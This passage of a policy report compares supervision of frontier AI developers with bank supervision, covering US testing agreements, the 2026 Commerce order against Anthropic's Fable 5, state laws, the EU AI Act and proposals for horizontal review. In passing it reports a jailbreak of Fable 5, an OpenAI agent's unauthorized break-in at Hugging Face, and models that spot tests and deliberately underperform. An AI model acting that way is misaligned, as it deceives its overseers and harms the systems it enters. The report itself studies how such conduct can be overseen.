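| European Union | Yes | Yes | No | It can, but doesn't have to | Yes, up to a recall |
| United Kingdom | No | On agreed terms | Depends on the agreement | Yes, in published trends | No |

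### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

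Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to discuss hacking. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI therefore sees the unreleased models of several rivals and could give them all the same test, which is most of what a horizontal review needs. But the agreements are voluntary, and so are the improvements CAISI hopes to encourage. A developer that disliked CAISI's conclusions could presumably withhold its next model, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away. CAISI also has no equivalent of a matter requiring attention (MRA).

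Outsiders have recently had less information about AI capabilities. The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

President Trump set up a second channel on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, rather than the developer, sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not know exactly what the threshold is.

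Under the order, a developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which are selected organizations that get it early. Press accounts such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describe this as 30 days before *public* release, which comes later. The access is subject to confidentiality, security and nondisclosure requirements. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a mandatory license for AI models.

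The classified test covers only hacking. A developer could still tell CAISI if it found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the order sets no threshold for that capability.

### The unpublished framework

The White House had to turn the order into a working procedure by August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reported that officials then went through the final version with representatives of those three companies and Meta. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

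Officials showed the document at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August 4, described parts of the framework. It covers closed models (those that developers don't let others download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define which abilities or risks qualify. One of Axios' sources summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

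That last detail recalls the confusion over who had authority to act on Silicon Valley Bank.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

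The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, dated October 30. It has 30 records totaling 60 pages:

- The framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority.
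- 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

The government's grounds for withholding the records included national security, trade secrets, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of advice inside government. It didn't use the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 8, which covers only bank examinations and similar material. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of early November.

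The case for secrecy is fairly good for the 28 messages, because the government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which would be valuable to a rival. The case is weaker for the framework. Bank supervisors keep their findings secret but publish most of their rules, so anyone can look up what a CAMELS rating measures or who may see an examination report. The White House has kept the rules secret as well. Some details, such as where the government stores the models, might help an attacker, but the government could black those out and publish the rest. The FDIC's crypto letters caused trouble partly because banks didn't know what would satisfy the agency, and AI companies may have the same problem, since they can't take the framework document home.

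### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it didn't have to rely on cooperation. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also offered trusted organizations Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* explains. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

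The trigger was a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. A US company took the concern to senior officials. Under the proposal based on banking, developers would report on their own models, whereas this report came from another company that builds AI models. A supervisor should take such reports seriously, since outsiders often notice what a developer has missed, but it should also expect some of them to be self-serving.

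Anthropic disputed the government's reasons the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but through a transparent process set by Congress.

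A bank that disputed an MRA could not have published such a statement. The Commerce Department didn't publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. For a while, almost everything the public knew about the order therefore came from Anthropic.

The two sides settled fairly quickly. On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. In the letter allowing this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Four days later he withdrew the license requirement altogether in a second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored both models on July 1, according to its *Redeploying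 Fable 5* (2026). By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time.

The dispute lasted less than three weeks, while some banks waited more than a year for an answer about crypto. Publicity probably sped up the resolution. But a shutdown that affects hundreds of millions of people is also much more urgent than a bank's unlaunched Bitcoin app, and officials might have moved just as fast in private.

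The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled export. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote use, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

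Export law also limited Commerce to requiring a license for foreigners, which had little to do with the flaw, since an American could have used the same jailbreak. An examiner would have told Anthropic to fix the safeguard by a certain date.

### Whether the government treated rivals alike

The government's order against Fable 5 may have singled out Anthropic for a problem that the whole industry shared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that, after two weeks of investigation, many less capable models were found to spot the same software flaws, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the accounts of the episode mentions a similar order against another company's model.

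However, a demonstration shows only the minimum that a jailbreak can do. If the same trick had also worked for harder tasks, it would have been more dangerous on a stronger model, and Anthropic's model was probably stronger. Thezvi's blog post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and concludes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos differed substantially in hacking ability. Those tests used an earlier preview of Mythos, not the June version, but they still give a reason other than favoritism to treat the two companies differently. Anthropic responds that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

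The government did restrain OpenAI two weeks later, but more gently. OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public on June 26. At the government's request, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of arrangement to become "the long-term default".

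Both companies ended up with roughly the same result, a staged release. But OpenAI got a request before launch and lost 13 days, while Anthropic got a legal order after launch and had to withdraw a product from its customers. Part of the difference may be timing, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Its author, Adam Conner, also points to existing hostility between the government and Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department in court since February over whether to label the company a supply chain risk. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration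 might have done the same. But he worries that nobody can tell a legitimate restriction from a vindictive one while the rules are secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

A quick horizontal review would have helped here. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it could have asked for permission to try the same jailbreak on each company's best model. If the others had failed too, the government could have asked all five for a fix. If only Fable 5 had failed badly, the order would have been much easier to defend. Investigators eventually made such a comparison, but only after Anthropic had shut the models down.

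The framework would not have covered Kimi K2.7 in any case, because its developer is Chinese and the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Even if all American companies face the same requirement, their users can still switch to a model like that.

Companies also lacked a shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The standard could eventually make jailbreak findings comparable across companies, as the shared definition of capital made stress test results comparable across banks.

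### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

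A capability finding usually isn't an incident in this sense. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A high score on a hacking test doesn't qualify, and even a real break-in may not. Axios reported that state laws don't cover an OpenAI agent's 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The likely reason is that nobody was physically hurt.

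Another part of SB 53 comes closer to the banking model. Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. OpenAI's finding about Astra, a model it hadn't released, would seem to belong in such a summary. But the company does the assessment itself, the state gets only a summary, and three months is a long time when rivals may be that close behind.

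The public can't get these summaries or the incident reports through California's public-records law. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The developer remains free to publish its own findings. California doesn't make the reports government property, whereas the Federal Reserve treats its bank ratings as its own property.

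Starting in January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report on the incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. The report won't cover the internal assessments, so it won't show whether several developers are nearing the same threshold. The state can't order a developer to stop training or add a safeguard. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, but a developer that honestly reports an alarming risk and has followed its own published safety plan hasn't violated the law.

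New York's RAISE Act places its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. AI developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once they determine that one has occurred. The department already gives banks 72 hours to report many cybersecurity incidents.

Reports that AI developers file with New York's banking regulator don't automatically get the confidentiality that bank examination reports have. Section 36(10) of the state's Banking Law makes examination reports confidential and protects them from subpoenas, but it covers only banks and the other kinds of financial firm it lists, which don't include AI developers. A developer's incident report also isn't an examination report. Its confidentiality has to come from the RAISE Act itself or from the state's general rules on public records, which let agencies withhold trade secrets.

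New York's AI office sits in a department that employs bank examiners, but it has no comparable power to examine AI developers. It will collect reports and publish its own each year, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office's location could still matter later, because the department would know how to run inspections if the legislature ever wanted them.

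OpenAI would prefer a single national system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to write the California and New York laws, and a similar Illinois bill, into federal law and override state laws. The proposal would also strengthen CAISI. One agency would then receive every developer's reports and could also test the models, which neither California nor New York can do.

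### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to bank supervision on paper. It puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees these developers.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across Europe, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require the developer to provide access. It can also tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market under Article 93. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

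Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the law. Signatories of its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each covered model, usually before they put it on the European market. The report describes what the model can do, which risks the developer found and why the developer considers them acceptable. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it, and the AI Office can ask it for information.

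The code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents. A developer has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Officials may ask only for information they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule goes further than American banking law, since the Federal Reserve keeps its examination files for a long time. Deletion makes theft less damaging, but it would also make it harder for an inspector general to work out years later what officials had known, as one did with Wells Fargo.

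The confidentiality duty binds the officials, not the developer, so a company that sends the AI Office a worrying result can announce it the same day or warn its rivals, subject to competition law.

The AI Office can compare companies but is not obliged to. Signatories follow the same outline in their reports, so the office could compare the sections on hacking and ask the weaker developers to explain themselves. But each developer still chooses many of its own tests, so the scores may not be comparable. The enforcement powers are also only four months old. The model report is tied to a release in Europe, so if a developer keeps a model for its own use, a finding like the one about Astra might not reach the office until the developer is ready to sell the model.

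### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute has the weakest legal powers in the table and comes closest to carrying out a horizontal review. It began work in November 2023 as part of the government's technology department. It can't require developers to hand over models, but they have let it test many, often before release.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on more than 30 models. The report mostly gives results without naming the models, so readers can see how fast the field is moving but not who is ahead. For example, it says the models succeeded about half the time on apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

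The method shares two strengths with a horizontal review. The same testers use similar tests on competing companies' models, and they publish the general lesson without giving names, much as the Federal Reserve does in its reports on the range of practice at banks. The method is arguably better in one way, because the testers measure the model directly, while bank examiners must infer a good deal from paperwork.

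This arrangement mainly lacks the follow-up that bank examiners do. The institute can privately tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but the developer decides what to do about it. The institute sends no letter with a deadline, and no committee checks whether it has been equally demanding with each company. It also sees only what developers choose to share. A company with an embarrassing model could skip the test, and readers of an anonymous report wouldn't notice that the model was missing.

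The institute sometimes names the models it evaluates. In April 2026 it evaluated Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Naming models gives rivals more information, but it also lets outsiders check whether governments are being fair. Some of the best public evidence in the June debate over whether Anthropic deserved to be singled out came from this British agency.

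### Sharing between governments

Bank supervisors can share confidential information with their counterparts abroad. Article 78 of the EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with those regulators that protects it adequately.

For the most capable models, though, foreign governments have needed both the developer's goodwill and the US government's permission. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from the current version. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that this cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, who were using the model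 to find weaknesses before attackers did. When Commerce first relaxed the order, only American organizations regained access. In August, according to Axios, it was still unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner under the new framework.

Liz Kendall, then the UK technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that the UK would cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Through this cooperation, those countries could get test results without running the tests themselves. But the institute depends on developers for access, so it has to be careful about what it passes on.

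Financial officials have a particular interest in AI capability findings because a model like Mythos might break into the software that banks run on. In April, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called in the largest banks to discuss the model. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, described such meetings as extremely beneficial and said that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. Small US banks and large foreign banks face much the same risk as the banks at the meeting.

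Bowman also chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. The committee has been preparing a report on sound ways for financial firms to use AI, and Bowman suggested that countries also consider making their cybersecurity expectations more consistent. That would help banks prepare, but supervisors outside the US still wouldn't learn what a new model could do. A finance ministry that wants to know whether an unreleased American model can break into its country's banks has to ask, and neither the developer nor the US government has a general duty to answer.

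## Whether the banking model could serve AI threshold regulation

No government yet has a procedure for turning one developer's capability finding into a requirement for its rivals. Several people have proposed all or part of one, some of them starting from bank supervision.

### The proposals

Wills makes the most direct argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research group GovAI. Wills would give AI supervisors the same kind of access and discretion that bank supervisors have. By law, developers would have to accept supervision to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would read test results, request more information and observe internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke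 a license.

Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks AI qualifies, partly because fixed rules would go out of date quickly.

A more intensive version would give each developer continuous monitoring and a dedicated team, as nuclear power plants and the largest banks have. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The worst AI risks may arise before release, while a developer uses its newest model to help build the next one, so an examination timed to the release would come too late. Continuous monitoring is expensive, but it would cover only the handful of American companies at the frontier.

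Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took one idea from banking. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. That was in September. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, give the details:

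- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
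- The government would block models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

In Anthropic's plan, only the use of embedded evaluators comes from banking. The testing follows aviation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares an earlier version of the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime. The waiting period has no obvious counterpart in either industry. Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development.

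Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argued in October that Amodei had left out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after an unwelcome decision. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. An evaluator who only has a desk in the building is closer to an auditor than a supervisor. The November plan adds a power to stop training, but gives it to the government, not the evaluators.

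The proposal closest to a horizontal review is in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis. A government coordinator would collect reports from all the developers and look for patterns that no developer could see alone, such as several of them crossing a capability threshold at about the same time.

### One finding and four developers

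Suppose developers A, B, C and D each have an unreleased model. In a test, A's model breaks into a well-defended network with no human help, which puts it over a cyber threshold. A tells the supervisor, which tests the other three models the same way. B's and C's models are also over the threshold, and D's is just under it. The supervisor can then write privately to each company or impose a common requirement on all four.

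| Step | What A knows | What B and C know | What D knows | What the supervisor knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes its finding | Its own result | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A reports it | Its own result | Nothing | Nothing | A's result |
| The supervisor tests the others | Its own result | Someone may have found something | Someone may have found something | A's result |
| The results come in | Its own result | Each knows its own result | Its own result | All four results |
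| *Either* private letters go out | What A must do | What each must do | What D must do | Everything above |
| *Or* a common requirement goes out | All four face the same rule | All four face the same rule | The same, and that a rival is probably over the threshold | Everything above |

Private letters reveal less and can fit each case. The supervisor might tell A, B and C to stop training until they improve their security, and tell D to give notice before it trains its model further. But A, B and C would each have stopped without knowing whether anyone else had, which was A's original problem.

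A common requirement solves that problem but gives D grounds to complain, since D hasn't crossed any threshold. As a compromise, the supervisor could add a sentence to each private letter stating that every developer at or near the threshold has received equivalent instructions. A would learn what it most needs to know, and the details of the instructions could still differ between developers.

Either version works only if six premises hold:

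1. The supervisor learns of the finding.
2. It can compare the four models fairly.
3. It can act on all four without passing on A's method.
4. It can do this in weeks.
5. It has the necessary authority and staff.
6. The developers and the public trust a decision when they can't see the evidence.

### Whether A would report its finding

A developer that reports a capability finding could lose its lead if the supervisor stops it immediately but takes months to check its competitors. Mehta warns that if stricter controls follow a milestone, developers may conceal their progress or race to reach the milestone before the controls take effect. The FDIC's open-ended crypto pauses gave banks a similar reason to keep quiet.

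A developer gains little by hiding a result that the supervisor will soon discover anyway. If the supervisor regularly tests every developer's newest model, hiding a result delays its discovery by a few weeks and exposes the developer to a penalty. Evaluators inside the company make hiding it even harder. Applying the same requirement to every developer also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of reporting honestly, because it slows rivals too.

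Developers sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did with its early warning about Astra. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. But OpenAI decided for itself what would follow from the finding, and it might have been less forthcoming if an agency could have halted its work indefinitely.

A developer can also fail to report something because it hasn't understood what it saw. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into some of Hugging Face's systems. A duty to report capability findings wouldn't have covered those two months. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that oversight today is mostly retrospective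 and relies on information from the regulated company. It recommends giving human reviewers real-time access to logs and test results.

The first premise is therefore reasonable if reporting is compulsory and the supervisor tests on a schedule, but doubtful if everything depends on A's goodwill.

### Whether the results are comparable

A model's score depends on the tools it can use and on how hard the testers try. If A's engineers spent months getting the best out of their own model and the supervisor spends a week on D's, a lower score for D's model may be poor evidence of what it can do.

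Mehta proposes a measure of testing effort that takes some of this into account:

Weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The total is the sum of all testers' weighted hours. Independence is scored up to 1. Access is scored 1.0 for testers who can see the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who get more generous use than ordinary customers, and 0.2 for those who can only send prompts.

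Suppose independent testers spend 400 hours on B's model with full access and 1,000 hours on D's model with prompts alone. B's model gets 400 × 1 × 1.0 = 400 weighted hours, and D's gets 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200. By this measure, D's model was examined half as thoroughly even though the testers spent more than twice as long on it. Mehta calls the access weights (1.0 and 0.2 here) placeholders, and the formula measures testing effort, not danger. The example still shows why a supervisor shouldn't just collect four scores and rank them.

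One team could test all four models with the same access, time and tools, but that would create a different unfairness, because a model may perform much better with the tools its own developer built for it. The supervisor could run each test with both the common tools and the developer's, and count the higher score. This would stop a company from benefiting too much from its choice of method, roughly as bank rules do. Some banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, but under the latest international standard the result can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

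Neither approach deals with a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Researchers have shown that advanced models can do this, a problem bank examiners don't face when they review loans.

These errors mostly understate what a model can do, since one that fails to break into the network might succeed with better tools or more effort. A successful break-in is direct evidence of the ability, so the results for B and C are firmer than the result for D. The supervisor therefore has a good reason to include D in the common requirement despite its score.

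### Whether A's method stays secret

If developer A's model simply became better at hacking as it grew, the supervisor only needs to know which ability to test for. It can set its own hacking tasks without keeping A's training methods on file. Mehta's reporting form follows the same principle, so developers provide evidence of the ability and describe the state of their security, but don't have to submit the model or commercially sensitive details.

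The supervisor's job is harder if A has discovered a new way to bring out an ability that existing models have, for example by organizing hundreds of copies into a team. The supervisor then has to use A's technique to test B, C and D properly. If it runs the tests on those companies' computers, their logs will record the technique. If it uses government computers, the three companies must hand over copies of their most valuable models. Bank examiners rarely face this dilemma, because a method for spotting bad loans isn't dangerous in itself.

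The requirement also reveals information, as in the earlier calculation in which a rival's estimate rose from 20% to 69%. In the four-developer case this does less damage, because B and C already know from their own results that the ability is within reach. D learns the most and might be tempted to catch up. The supervisor can limit that temptation by binding D as well, but D will still have the information.

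### Whether the supervisor could act in weeks

The Federal Reserve can take four or five months to prepare and write up a horizontal review. Mehta puts AI's capability cycle at weeks to quarters, and Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A five-month review might well reach its conclusions after all four companies had moved on to newer models.

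With Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to go from its announcement on August 7 to its confirmation on September 1, with full access to its own model and a strong incentive to hurry. As a rough estimate, a supervisor with tests ready in advance might check three other models in parallel in a similar time. It would probably need longer the first time because it would be learning to use three unfamiliar systems.

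Amodei's waiting period could provide that time. If every developer had to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, the supervisor could test B, C and D before A's model started speeding up A's research. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, but that would not have been long enough even for OpenAI's work on Astra. Such a wait also covers only the use of a model to build its successor, so A could still release the model or get ahead in some other way unless the supervisor imposed a temporary hold.

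A hold on training needs an agreed trigger and an end date. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed beforehand, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A supervisor could similarly freeze further training for 30 days, with the option to renew, whenever a developer reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A widening gap would be a sign that developers were starting new models before anyone had resolved the questions about the old ones. They acknowledge that a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

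Fast procedures don't help if the supervisor hesitates to use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it had not used the strongest by the time the bank collapsed in March 2023. American supervisors also hesitated with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month. An AI supervisor would have less time to decide whether to act, and no central bank could rescue the situation afterward with a loan.

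### Authority and staff

A bank can't open without a charter or attract many depositors without deposit insurance, so its supervisors have strong power over it from the start. An AI developer can begin training a model without either, as long as it has enough money and computer chips.

Wills would fix this by making supervision a condition of large training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. That would suit the four-developer case, because a supervisor needs authority over B before it knows whether B's model is dangerous. Amodei's plan is about as strict as Wills's. Parekh (2026), in a follow-up also called *AI*, calls mandatory testing combined with capability thresholds close to "a license to train".

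The United States has no such law. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive the reports and CAISI could do the testing, but acknowledges that neither can currently compel developers to report. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate.

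Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract. They point out that before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumors spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislation came later. Four AI developers could likewise agree to let an outside body stop certain training runs and to pay for that body through a common fund.

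The bank clearing house is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for an AI safety agreement. Expulsion hurt a bank because it lost a convenient way to settle payments with other banks. A developer expelled from a safety agreement would lose some reputation but would no longer be bound by the agreement's terms. The agreement would therefore need a real penalty, such as a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it leaves. It would also need protection from competition law.

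Supervising AI developers would take fewer people than it might seem, but finding people with the right skills would be harder. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 level of 15 to 20 people per company, four developers would need 60 to 80 supervisors, plus a team to compare the developers. Those people could earn far more at the companies they oversee, though Wills hopes that public service and decision-making power will attract some of them. Some supervisors would also come to identify with the developers, or go easy on a future employer.

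Banking has some remedies for supervisors who grow too close to the companies they oversee. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company every few years, make them wait before taking a job at one, and have other officials review their work. Horizontal reviews, which compare several companies at once, also help because a supervisor who has grown too fond of one company must explain to colleagues why it should get gentler treatment than another. The government could also license private supervisors, which could pay better salaries, but they would compete for developers' business, and a developer might choose the most lenient.

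### Trusting a verdict nobody can inspect

When the supervisor tells B to stop training, B can examine its own test but not A's or C's, so it must take the supervisor's word that it is being treated equally. The public has even less information. Developers have reason to worry about this after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. In his plan, Amodei calls for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

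Mehta takes the danger of a hostile supervisor more seriously than most. An official with the power to stop any developer could punish a company that had fallen out of political favor, use safety reports to spy on its abilities, or demand secret access to its products. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, court review of major decisions, and an expiry date for the supervisor's powers unless legislators renew them.

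A supervisor can also disclose what it did without revealing what it found. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials keep a decision's contents secret, but never its existence. In the four-developer case, the supervisor could announce that it had tested every frontier developer's models for hacking ability and imposed a temporary requirement, which it would review by a certain date. It could publish how often developers challenged its decisions and how often it changed them. Judges or inspectors with access to all four files could hear B's appeal and confirm that C faced the same restrictions.

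B might still not be satisfied. Banks put up with the Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models for years, but they eventually sued. By then they had seen many ordinary decisions from their supervisors, whereas an AI supervisor's first important decision might be an order to stop work worth billions of dollars. The AI supervisor would do better to start with small requirements, so that developers could judge its fairness before it had to impose a large one.

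### What this would do for conditional pauses

Several developers have promised safeguards on terms that let them back out if rivals don't match them. Anthropic's original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because the danger depends on what every developer does. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

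An Anthropic employee's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise it to remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. That clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

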